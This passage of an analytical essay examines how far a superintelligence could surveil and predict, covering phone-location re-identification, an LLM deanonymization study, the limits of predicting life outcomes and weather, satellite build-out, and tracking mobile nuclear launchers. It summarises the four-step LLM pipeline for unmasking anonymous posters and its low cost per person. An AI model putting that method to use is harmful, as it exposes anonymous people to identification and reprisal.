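*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from very little data. In its story, people with an average IQ of 140 notice stars flickering in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After a month and a half they have about 4.2 million bits, which seem to be a picture of a world with different physics. Two more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the third, physicists largely understand how objects in that world move.

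Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the most probable one. He accepted that each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. But a few million bits could in principle halve the possibilities a few million times, far more than is needed to identify a theory of physics that fits on a page.

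A bit counts towards this total only if its value depends on which theory is true. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argued in 2023 that a video of an apple contains almost no such bits. A large amount of data doesn't guarantee many of them, since a 400-megapixel camera records plenty of data even with its lens cap on. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about 3 trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds, that force would move each apple by about a nanometre.

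A webcam can easily record an apple falling, but the fall has many possible explanations. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Constant acceleration can fit any three positions, so three frames cannot show whether the acceleration is constant. The predictions of Newton's theory and general relativity differ by roughly a billionth of the distance the apple falls, about a million times too small for a webcam to record. Physicists told the two theories apart by measuring Mercury's orbit over many decades and the bending of starlight during an eclipse.

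titotal showed readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics. The programs that generated them didn't use Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity, so no mind could have deduced either theory from the pictures.

The disagreement is partly about what it means to consider a hypothesis. Mathematicians had invented curved geometries before Einstein needed them, and a superintelligence could probably write down general relativity without seeing an apple fall. But it would need the right measurements to rank the theory above its rivals. Similarly, an observer can easily list every barn that might contain a missile launcher, but the list does little to help find the launcher. A superintelligence would still be much better than people at choosing what to measure next, so it might need far fewer measurements.

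### Four places and times

A few observations are enough to identify the right answer when they rule out nearly all the others. Phone location records can identify people this way because few people go to the same places at the same times. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) studied the movements of 1.5 million people and found that knowing where a person was at four times was enough to single out 95 percent of them. The records contained no names and gave only the hour and the phone mast.

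Rough arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose that in any given hour, one person in 5,000 uses a particular mast. In a record of 1.5 million people, about 300 would match a single place and time. If people moved independently, only 0.06 people on average would also match a second one by chance. Real people share neighbourhoods and commuting routes, so it takes a few more observations to tell them apart. Blurring the data protects privacy only a little. In the study, uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would single out only about a fifth fewer people.

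Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested critics' argument that people would blend into the crowd in a record of a whole country. In three months of phone data on a million people, four location points singled out 98 percent of them, and two singled out 69 percent. Using a statistical model, they estimated that four points would still single out 93 percent of people in a record of 60 million. They also calculated a minimum that does not depend on the details of the model, of 22 percent for four points and 87 percent for five.

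The share of people who can be singled out varies with how often they use their phones. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research Using Mobile Phone* (2015) reports that in Shenzhen, where many users made few calls, four points singled out nearly 75 percent of users, and more points raised this only to about 80 percent.

To identify the person behind a unique phone record, the watcher has to learn from another source, perhaps tagged photographs or card payments, where a named person was on four occasions. The record then reveals everywhere else that person took the phone.

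### Names behind anonymous posts

Phone records are easy to compare because every entry has the same form. Newer AI models can also compare ordinary writing, which has no fixed form. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to match 987 profiles on the professional network LinkedIn to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They chose people who had linked the two accounts themselves, then removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The AI had to find each person among about 89,000 forum users.

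The system worked in four steps:

1. A language model summarised what each person had revealed, such as jobs, interests and places.
2. A program turned each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar people had similar numbers, and picked the 100 forum users closest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. One model chose the likeliest of the 100, and a stronger model checked the choice.
4. The stronger model stated how confident it was, and the system withheld any answer below a threshold.

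The table gives the share of people each method found when the researchers set the threshold so that 99 percent of its answers were right.

| Method | People found |
|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% |
| Steps 1 and 2 only | 4.4% |
| All four steps, with brief reasoning by the checking model | 36.0% |
| All four steps, with longer reasoning by the checking model | 45.1% |

All the methods started from the same people's posts and profiles, so the gains came from extracting more information from that data. The last two rows differ only in how long one model reasoned. When the researchers accepted 90 percent accuracy instead, longer reasoning made no difference.

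The amount people had written still limited the results. In another test, the system matched two sets of a Reddit user's posts about films. At 90 percent accuracy, it found 3 percent of the users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their forum account to their real name are probably easier to find than people trying to hide. Everyone the researchers searched for was in the candidate pool, which a real investigator could not assume. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. An AI agent with web search tried to identify 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those answers correct.

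The researchers think the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice. The main change is therefore the cost. An agent searching the web cost $1 to $4 per person. An investigator who needed hours for each person could study only a few important targets, but at $4 each, a government could investigate a million anonymous critics for $4 million.

### Predicting how lives turn out

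Finding the person who matches a record is easier than predicting what that person will do years later. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict how American children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, mostly from before the child turned ten. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results for six outcomes, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent lost a job.

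R², the measure used to score the predictions, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than it would be from guessing the average every time. A simple model with four pieces of information did nearly as well as the best entries. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to what happened.

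Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions of grades had failed. They divided the error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences between children who look identical in the data. Learning error arises when a model misestimates the average result for such children. Greater intelligence can reduce only learning error. Even if each of the 12,942 pieces of information were a yes-or-no answer, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived, so a model trained on a few thousand families has to extrapolate most of the pattern.

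The interviews also revealed a lot that was missing from the data. One girl's father had died after she was surveyed at age nine. The best model predicted that a boy called Charles would average 3.15 on a four-point scale, but he got 1.75 in a term when he took online classes in the basement and played video games. His grades recovered after his mother stopped letting him study there. No analysis of the earlier surveys could have predicted that term, but his internet provider's records might have shown the games as he played them. A state that can keep collecting data can therefore remove some of this irreducible error.

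Two studies from 2026 tested whether the contest's result applied more widely. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The most predictable outcomes, with R² above 0.6, included the children's height and whether their parents were married to each other. For height, a model that used only the child's sex and relative height at age nine did nearly as well as the best one.

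Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, had much more data. They asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some teams used a survey whose participants included 987 people with known outcomes for training. Others used government records of the entire population, with about 4 million people for training. The best models achieved the following:

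| Data | Future parents identified | Predicted parents who had a child |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 66% | 91% |
| Government records | 64% | 55% |

Births were more common among the people in the survey, so these figures are hard to compare directly. But when the researchers tested both models on the same people, the one using government records still did not predict better. The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether they intended to have children. A model using only the answers to that question did better than most of the 69 entries based on the survey. That one question was therefore more useful for prediction than decades of tax, housing and employment records on millions of people. An AI that read people's private messages might often learn their intentions without asking.

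The researchers also simulated how much of the uncertainty comes from chance in conception and pregnancy. They estimated that an ideal model would have an F1 score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey, where F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the two columns of the table. The best entry scored 0.76. Better data or methods could improve the predictions considerably before reaching this limit, though other kinds of chance, such as meeting a partner, probably make the real limit lower.

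Neither study tested the AI models of late 2026. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and left newer ones for later work. In the 2024 Dutch contest, a language model and another large AI model trained on people's life histories both scored 0.57 on the government records, slightly below an older method's 0.59. Current models might do better, but Sivak and colleagues found that very different methods gave similar scores and failed on many of the same people, which suggests that much of the information needed for better predictions was not in the data.

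Things that persist are much easier to predict. In the phone data that Farzanehfar and colleagues studied, more than 85 percent of the average person's activity took place at ten locations, so a watcher who knows those places has a good idea of where to look for that person tomorrow. Large groups are also more predictable than their members. If 1,000 people each independently have a 15 percent chance of having a child, about 150 of them will, give or take 11, even if nobody can predict which ones. A police force could use similar arithmetic to decide how many officers a city needs, but not whom to arrest.

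### Why forecasts run out

In some physical systems, even perfect knowledge of the laws gives only a short forecast. A system is chaotic if small errors in its measured starting state grow exponentially. If the error doubles at a steady rate, the length of a useful forecast is:

forecast time ≈ doubling time × log2(largest acceptable error ÷ starting error)

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of precision adds only one doubling time to the forecast. A thousandfold improvement adds about ten, because ten doublings multiply precision by 1,024.

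| Improvement in measurement | Extra forecast if errors double every 2 days | Extra forecast if errors double every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 days | 3.3 hours |
| 1,000 times | 20 days | 10 hours |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 days | 20 hours |

In a weather forecast, errors in the position of a large storm take a day or two to double, while errors in a single thundercloud can double within hours and then spread to larger scales. Better measurements of the clouds therefore add little to the forecast. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described this problem in 1969, and forecasters have usually put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

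Some systems become unpredictable much sooner. If the error in a pinball's position grew fivefold at every bounce, an error the width of an atom would reach about 10 cm after 13 bounces. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely position and speed can be measured together, so better instruments could not extend this forecast much.

### A weather forecast with hindsight

In 2025, the atmospheric scientists Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim tested the two-week limit on weather forecasting with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran two forecasts for each day of 2020, compared each with the weather that followed, and calculated which changes to the starting conditions would have made it more accurate. On average, the changes cut the error at ten days by 86 percent, and the adjusted forecasts remained more accurate for over 30 days than a guess based on the usual climate.

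The rules of the weather model GraphCast stayed the same, so it was capable of much longer forecasts than it normally produces. This suggests that better knowledge of today's weather would help more than a better model. Satellite and balloon readings may already contain some of that knowledge, and an AI might extract it without new sensors. The rest would require more or better instruments.

However, no forecaster could have made these adjustments at the time, because they depended on weather that had not happened yet. The method could change millions of starting values, so it could also compensate for GraphCast's mistakes. Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving the adjusted starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather. The largest reduction in that model's error was 21 percent, four days into the forecast. If the adjustments had only made the starting conditions more accurate,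 Pangu-Weather should have improved much more.

GraphCast's simulated atmosphere may also be easier to predict than the real one. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors seen in physics-based models. If GraphCast has the same weakness, its month-long forecasts are possible partly because it leaves out the error growth that limits real forecasts. The experiment is good evidence that ten-day forecasts can improve, but only weak evidence that anyone could forecast the weather on a particular day a month ahead.

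### Far from omniscient, far beyond humans

Heninger and Johnson used chaos to argue that a superintelligence may be barely better than people at some tasks, because the information needed to do them well is unobtainable. They extended the argument to the human brain. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and if the same is true of whole brains, some of what people do would be impossible to predict, which would make it harder for an AI to manipulate someone precisely over a long period. They described the effect of chaos on the whole brain as an open question.

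Much about a chaotic system is still predictable. Forecasters cannot know whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but they know how often it usually rains there in that month. A superintelligence might find patterns of this kind that people have missed. In some systems, however, even the long-run averages change unpredictably.

One reader objected that an AI can surpass humans without being omniscient, and imagined one that could do the work of ten trillion capable people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal. Such an AI could not forecast next year's weather, but it would far exceed humanity at science, engineering and planning. Readers also found it unsurprising that nobody can forecast exactly what a person will think or do days ahead. They doubted that this makes people hard to manipulate, since many humans are already good at manipulating others.

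Heninger and Johnson wrote that many tasks can be done much better than humans do them. In surveillance, their argument matters most when an observer has to predict far ahead without new observations. An observer with a camera on every corner only needs to predict a driver's route as far as the next corner, which a person could do. If the next picture comes six hours later, even a superintelligence may have to search hundreds of roads.

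## How long new sensors take to build

An observer who wants the next picture in six minutes instead of six hours needs about sixty times as many satellites. The lead time for military equipment, from the decision to build it to its working in the field, is often very long. The average American weapon programme takes about 12 years to deliver, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for the US Congress.

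### From a drawing to a working sensor

| Step | What takes the time | Where a very capable AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Calculations, drawings, software | Almost everywhere, except in experiments |
| Factory | Construction, delivery of machine tools | Planning and layout |
| Parts | Suppliers' queues, slow processes | Choosing parts that are easier to get |
| Testing | Vibration, vacuum and endurance tests | Replacing some tests with simulations |
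| Launch or installation | Rockets, ships, weather, permission | Scheduling |
| Calibration | Observing known targets and correcting errors | Analysing the results |

Suppose a new camera satellite takes 24 months to design, 18 to get a factory ready, 12 to make and test the first batch, 3 to launch and 6 to calibrate, for a total of 63 months. An AI that finished the design in a week would make that step about a hundred times faster, but the project would still take about 39 months, which is only 1.6 times faster overall.

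To save more, the AI would have to overlap the steps or shorten the physical ones. It could order machine tools before the design was final, at the risk of ordering the wrong ones. Some physical steps are hard to shorten. The University of Arizona lets the glass of an 8.4 m telescope mirror cool for about three months, because glass that cools too fast traps stress and can crack. Endurance tests are also slow. Engineers can age a bearing faster by running it hot, but they first need to know how heat affects its lubricant. A lubricant's sensitivity to heat ruined Albedo's satellite.

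Installation can be the slowest step. The earlier estimate for the South China Sea was 11,000 underwater sensors with a range of 10 km. If a ship can place ten a day, ten ships would need about 110 days to install them. Placing the 1.15 million sensors needed to cover all the oceans would take the same ten ships more than 31 years, or a thousand ships about four months. A government in a hurry can waive its own licensing rules for rockets and radio frequencies, but it still needs another country's permission to work in that country's waters.

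### A constellation that slipped

The US Space Development Agency, set up in 2019, was meant to show that the military could build satellites quickly. It is building a network of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit to detect and track missiles, at a cost of nearly $35 billion through 2029. It orders a new batch every two years. The agency planned to start launching the first operational batch in September 2024, but the first launch came a year later.

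The agency blamed its supply chain. Several contractors had chosen the same supplier for a key component, which then needed a redesign and a new round of tests. Two contractors switched suppliers, and one design needed another review nearly a year after the original.

GAO also found that the agency had overestimated how ready its technology was. The agency had planned to adapt commercial spacecraft, but they needed much more work than expected. NASA's technology readiness scale runs from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for equipment proven on real missions. One contractor's flight software began the programme at level 4, which means it had worked only in a laboratory. Another contractor, Raytheon, asked to end its contract for seven satellites within a year because it had underestimated how much software they needed.

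The ground system had similar trouble. Its contractor compared the work to different companies building railway tracks that didn't line up. The estimated cost of one piece of software rose from $743,000 to $6.8 million.

Calibrating the earlier demonstration satellites in orbit also took longer than planned. A contractor launched some of them without the software for analysing their own data, and the first of those received it in March 2025, after nearly two years in space. By then, companies had bought the materials for later batches, so it was too late to use much of what the demonstration could have taught them.

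A capable AI could have prevented many of these delays by writing the software, noticing that two companies had read a requirement differently, and simulating the connections between their systems. But the redesigned component would still have had to go through a factory and a test chamber. Pentagon cost analysts also expected each new batch of satellites to reset the learning that normally makes mass production cheaper, so an AI that redesigned its satellite every month might build fewer of them.

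### From 100 satellites a year to 4,500

Commercial companies have moved much faster. The world put an average of about 100 satellites a year into orbit between 2000 and 2010, and more than 2,800 in 2023, as Fetter and Sankaran found from the United Nations register. The UN estimates that the register includes around 88 percent of launched objects, according to Our World in Data's *Annual number of objects launched into space* (2026). Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026), a separate count by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, lists 2,908 satellites and other payloads in 2023 and a record 4,526 in 2025.

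The annual count rose from 100 in 2010 to 2,800 in 2023, doubling about every 2.7 years. Growth has since paused. McDowell's count for 2026 had reached 3,244 by about late September, which would put the full year slightly below 2025 at that pace.

Cheaper launches made much of this possible. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of reaching low orbit at about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. But SpaceX launched 85 percent of all spacecraft in 2025, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*. An AI that could not use SpaceX's rockets would have had to rely on the providers that launched the other 15 percent, or build its own rockets.

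Starlink is the largest satellite constellation so far. SpaceX launched the first Starlink satellites in 2019 (EarthSky, *10,000 Starlink satellites … and counting*, 2026) and had 10,020 in orbit on 17 March 2026 (Scientific American). On 26 November, Jonathan's Space Pages listed 11,177 working Starlinks among 17,316 active satellites. A single company can therefore put 10,000 satellites into orbit in about seven years without help from a superintelligence, and earn money from them while doing so.

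### Replacing what falls

Drag brings down a satellite in low orbit once it runs out of fuel, and its electronics and batteries also wear out. As with ground sensors, keeping N satellites in place means replacing N ÷ L of them each year, where L is their lifetime in years.

| Satellites in orbit | Replacements a year if each lasts 5 years | Compared with all payloads launched in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
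| 11,177 (Starlink in November 2026) | 2,200 | half |
| 81,000 (a map of the Earth every minute) | 16,200 | 3.6 times |
| 4.9 million (a picture of all land every second) | 980,000 | 217 times |

The same formula gives the maximum size of any fleet. If the world kept launching 4,526 satellites a year and each lasted five years, the number in orbit would rise to about 22,600 and then level off, because each new satellite would only replace an old one.

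Starlink already has substantial losses to replace. SpaceX had launched 11,724 Starlink satellites by April 2026, and 10,177 were still in orbit, according to KeepTrack's *No Major Anomalies* (2026). Their average lifetime is hard to measure because most are still working. Averaging only the dead ones would give too low a figure because it leaves out the satellites that have lasted longest. McDowell's *Starlink Lifetime Statistics*, on Jonathan's Space Pages, corrects for this with a method from medical statistics that also counts the years surviving satellites have lasted so far.

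Better engineering could lengthen a satellite's life, and doubling that life would halve the number of replacements. Flying higher would also reduce drag, but the pictures would be less detailed.

### What it costs to have one satellite in the right place

Replacing a constellation's satellites can cost more than the original constellation did. The best recent example comes from missile defence. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defence system, now called Golden Dome, that would include space-based interceptors: satellites that ram a missile while its engines are still burning. Aaron Stein, Jeffrey Lewis and Sam Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (September 2026), calculated how many interceptors the system would need.

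Like a camera, an interceptor is useful only when it is near its target. Its reach is its speed multiplied by the time available, which is the missile's burn time minus the delay before the interceptor sets off. If the missile burns for 100 seconds, the delay is 30 seconds and the interceptor flies at 4 km a second, the reach is 280 km. A circle of that radius covers about 246,000 square kilometres. The interceptors' orbits have to cover the band of the Earth between the latitude of northern North Korea and the same latitude in the southern hemisphere, an area of about 348 million square kilometres. So only about one interceptor in 1,400 is within reach at any moment, and stopping four missiles launched together takes more than 5,600 interceptors.

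The table gives results for interceptors that fly at 4 km a second, taken from FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), the published version of the study.

| Target | Delay | Interceptors | Initial cost | Replacement cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 North Korean mobile missiles | 15 s | 3,830 | $16.5 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 4 North Korean mobile missiles | 30 s | 5,646 | $24.3 billion | $4.9 billion |
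| 4 North Korean mobile missiles | 45 s | 9,141 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion |
| 110 missiles in a Chinese silo field | 30 s | 27,319 | $117.7 billion | $23.5 billion |

The North Korean missile in this example is hypothetical and burns unusually fast, while the Chinese one burns for 190 seconds. Stein and colleagues assumed that a fifth of the interceptors would need replacing every year, so within five years the owner would have paid for the constellation twice.

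Faster thinking would save money on missile defense. A 2003 study by the American Physical Society assumed that a solid-fuel missile would take 30 seconds to climb above the clouds, where satellites could detect it, and that the defender would need another 15 seconds to assess it. An AI that assessed it instantly would cut the delay from 45 to 30 seconds and the number of interceptors needed by 38 percent. Getting below 30 seconds would require sensors that detect the missile sooner, and would leave people no time to check whether the rocket was carrying a warhead or a satellite.

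These costs are probably far too low, because the study assumed a price of $1.3 million per interceptor, which it describes as the extreme low end. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $22 million per satellite. It also estimated that stopping ten missiles would take about 7,800 satellites, with at least 1,600 replacements a year and about 30,000 satellites in total over two decades, according to Norsk Luftvern's *Golden Dome* (2026). The office put the cost of the space-based part at $723 billion. The Trump administration has put the cost of the whole system, including ground-based parts, at about $185 billion, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* (2026).

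### Three doublings

Growing the fleet from 10,000 satellites to 81,000 requires about three doublings. That would take six years at two years per doubling, or nine months at three months per doubling. If the fleet instead kept adding satellites at Starlink's net pace between March and November 2026, the same growth would take more than 40 years.

Building the satellite fleet in nine months would require an enormous industry for a short time. The last doubling would add 40,000 satellites in three months. That is a rate of 160,000 a year, about 35 times the number launched worldwide in 2025. Once the fleet was complete, replacements would need only about a tenth of that capacity. An observer who could wait six years would need a much smaller industry.

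Whether anything could double so fast depends on how far AI can replace human workers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) considers an economy in which AI and robots do all the work. Today, building twice as many factories would help little because there are not enough people to staff them. If factories could also make their workers, most of their output could go into more factories and robots. Suppose all the machinery in such an economy is worth $100 and makes $70 worth of new machinery each year, beyond what is needed for repairs. If the new machines start work as soon as they are ready, the total stock of machinery doubles in about a year.

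Binder used government tables that record what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017. Assuming no new technology, Binder estimated a doubling time of about one year, or well under two years with construction delays. *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, from the same series, allowed for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and different production methods, and estimated four to eight months.

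Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, have considered even faster growth. *When will AI transform the physical world?* (Davidson and MacAskill, 2026) discusses three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. It also discusses the case for doubling times of a week. Energy would not stop the first few doublings. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a self-described rough note, estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now, enough for more than eleven doublings.

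Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, according to *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, which cites 2024 work by Daron Acemoglu. On that view, AI resembles earlier inventions such as electricity, which took decades to spread. Binder objects that a well-known estimate of this kind, a gain of about 1 percent of American output over ten years, assumed AI would stay as capable as it was in 2023. The objection is strong because AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

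| Assumption | Doubling time | Three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| World economy grows 3% a year | 23 years | 70 years |
| Binder, with construction delays | well under 2 years | well under 6 years |
| Binder, without delays | about 1 year | about 3 years |
| *Part 3* of the series | 4 to 8 months | 1 to 2 years |
| Forethought's fastest case | 1 week | 3 weeks |

However, Binder's yearly doubling describes an economy that has already reorganised itself around robots. If growth starts from today's factories, he expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in two, and overall production to take several years to double for the first time. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show such explosive growth is possible, but give very little indication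 of how likely it is. The tables also assume that every part arrives on time and fits, which the Space Development Agency's contractors could not achieve with a few hundred satellites.

A single industry can grow much faster than the economy around it, because it can take over other industries' workers and factories. American companies built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year, partly by converting car factories. If each of the 81,000 satellites weighed 500 kg, the fleet would weigh about 40,000 tonnes, less than a thousandth of the weight of the cars the world makes in a year. SpaceX designed its Starship rocket to lift more than 100 tonnes, so about 400 launches could carry the fleet. A determined government with a very capable AI might therefore manage two-year doublings without an industrial explosion, but three-month doublings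 would probably need something close to one.

### Time to respond

Nobody could launch tens of thousands of satellites in secret. McDowell publishes his count online, and governments track objects in orbit with radar. A rival would learn of the build-up while it was under way, but might misjudge the purpose, since a communications satellite can also carry a camera. A rival would get no such warning if an AI quietly took over existing phones and cameras.

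Rivals' options depend on their own lead times. Stein and colleagues describe Peresvet, a Russian laser built to dazzle spy satellites so that they cannot watch mobile missiles. Russia's defence minister said in 2019 that at least five missile divisions had it. Stein and colleagues also cite a 1990 American study which estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended interceptor satellites at about a fortieth of the satellites' cost. Russia and China have both tested weapons that can hit satellites, though these probably cost far more than the ones in that study.

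In nine months, a state could make decoys, build more sheds or change the routes its launchers take. It could not design and build a new class of submarine in that time, and might manage it in six years only with help from its own AI. A rival with similar AI could also respond faster, but it would be at a disadvantage if it fell behind. A two-year lead means four times the production if output doubles every year, and 256 times if it doubles every three months. A government that expected to fall so far behind might attack the satellites or their launch sites before the constellation was complete.

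## Finding every mobile missile launcher

A state that saw a rival launching tens of thousands of satellites would worry first about its own hidden weapons. Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their nuclear missiles on mobile launchers, heavy trucks that can drive to a launch site, raise the missile upright and fire it. Researchers have studied the search for these trucks more thoroughly than any other case of exhaustive surveillance. They have simulated it, estimated its cost and examined how similar past searches went.

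Mobile launchers matter for a second strike because missiles in fixed silos have become much easier to destroy. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Lieber and Press, International Security, 2017), a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. A mobile launcher has little protection except its movement. A nuclear warhead that lands close enough will wreck it, but the attacker has to know where it will be when the warhead arrives.

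### Five steps, repeated for weeks

To destroy a launcher on the move, an attacker has to do the following:

1. Detect it. A sensor registers a large vehicle.
2. Identify it. A person or a program decides whether the vehicle is a launcher, a decoy or an ordinary truck.
3. Keep hold of it. Sensors follow the vehicle, or record it again soon enough to be sure that it is the same one.
4. Update its position. Whenever the launcher is out of sight, the attacker works out where it could have gone.
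5. Strike it. A weapon has to arrive before the launcher leaves the area where the attacker believes it to be.

An attacker that wants to disarm a country needs accurate positions for all of its launchers at the same moment. Some launchers will be in shelters then, so tracking has to start days or weeks earlier and work in any weather. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, an unsigned proposal for research on mobile missiles, therefore describes tracking as estimating the probability that every launcher in the force is in each possible place, and updating these probabilities with each new observation.

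Suppose a launcher has left its shelter by one of four roads, all equally likely. A radar with a 90 percent chance of detecting a launcher passes over the first road and finds nothing. The chance that the launcher took that road falls from 25 percent to about 3 percent, and the chance for each other road rises to about 32 percent. A search that finds nothing is therefore useful evidence, and an AI that did this calculation for every launcher and every road would waste very little of it. But the evidence becomes outdated as soon as the launcher can move unseen again.

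### Warheads, misses and wrong trucks

A launcher that drives at 60 km an hour and stays unseen for ten minutes could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. An attacker who cannot narrow this down has to bombard the whole circle. The table assumes, for illustration, that one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km. The last column is for a launcher that can only drive forwards or back along a road with no turnings.

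| Time from last sighting to impact | Area where the launcher may be | Warheads to cover the area | Warheads to cover one road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 314 km² | at least 12 | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 1,257 km² | at least 45 | 7 |
| 42 minutes | 5,542 km² | at least 196 | 14 |

Retargeting and flight would take 42 minutes: 12 minutes to give a group of missiles new targets, which the US Air Force thought possible in 1988, and 30 minutes to fly between continents. Even if this took only ten minutes, destroying 100 launchers would require at least 1,200 warheads. China has about 600, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence. If an AI used road maps and bridge strengths to narrow each launcher's possible location to one road, the number required would fall to 400.

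A large arsenal can make up for poor tracking. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that the radar satellites then proposed could follow China's DF-31 missiles persistently if China took countermeasures. He still concluded that the missiles might not survive an American nuclear attack, because the American arsenal was so big.

The attacker also has to avoid losing track of any launcher. If it has a 99 percent chance of tracking each of 100 launchers, and the failures are independent, its chance of tracking all of them is only about 37 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, it would need about a 99.9 percent chance for each launcher. Failures may well be correlated, since a trick that hides one crew will probably hide others. In the extreme case, the attacker would have a 99 percent chance of tracking all 100 launchers and a 1 percent chance of tracking none, which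 would leave the victim's whole mobile force intact.

A search can also mistake other vehicles for launchers. Suppose a country disguises its 100 launchers as ordinary heavy trucks, as the Soviet Union once planned to, and 500,000 similar trucks use its roads. A program that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of those trucks reports 500 wrong targets along with the launchers. A second check, equally accurate and fully independent, would cut the wrong targets to fewer than one on average. But if each check also misses 1 percent of the launchers, requiring both to agree lowers the chance of identifying all 100 from 37 percent to about 13 percent. Real checks are also seldom independent, because a truck that resembles a launcher on one radar pass will probably resemble one on the next.

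### Fifty radar satellites

*Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents a detailed public model of the search. MacDonald designed several constellations of radar satellites and used Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a process many times with random variations, to estimate how often they would detect launchers. He also modelled how the searcher's uncertainty about the launchers' locations grew and shrank. To plan the attack, he used geometric tiling, which covers an area with a pattern of shapes, much as the explosions in the table above cover a circle. He then modelled attacks on two adversaries, one about as strong as the attacker and one weaker, using real nuclear forces as a guide.

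He found that a system capable of tracking launchers would need 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and would cost a few hundred billion dollars, which a rich country could afford. Radar satellites have become much cheaper since then, although the small ones survey far less ground. Cost alone would therefore not protect the launchers for long.

MacDonald nevertheless judged that such satellites were unlikely to threaten mobile missiles, because the countermeasures were cheap or already available. The Stanton proposal gives two reasons why hiding from radar satellites should be easier than finding launchers. One is that crews can predict when satellites will pass and move only in the gaps, so satellites that work perfectly may still record only empty roads. If each gap lasts 20 minutes, the area where a launcher could be hiding grows from 1,257 square kilometres after one gap to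 11,300 after three.

The other reason is that radar has no substitute at night and under cloud. A defender who can defeat the radar, for instance with jammers or simple decoys, reopens those gaps in coverage without defeating any other sensor. By contrast, a navy whose submarines are too loud may need years to make them quieter, and the proposal gives this as the reason some submarines stayed vulnerable for so long during the Cold War. The Stanton Foundation document calls its findings tentative.

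In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a talk given two years after the thesis, MacDonald (2023) added that other scholars had implicitly assumed that crews would operate their launchers badly. He argued that simple changes in how crews operate could make mobile missiles survivable today, and that technical countermeasures, some already in service, could keep them survivable into the near future.

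AI could make the satellites much cheaper without weakening this argument much. Human error is a better objection. Crews would have to hide correctly for weeks, and a watcher with enough patience and computing power could exploit each lapse.

### What the Cold War search achieved

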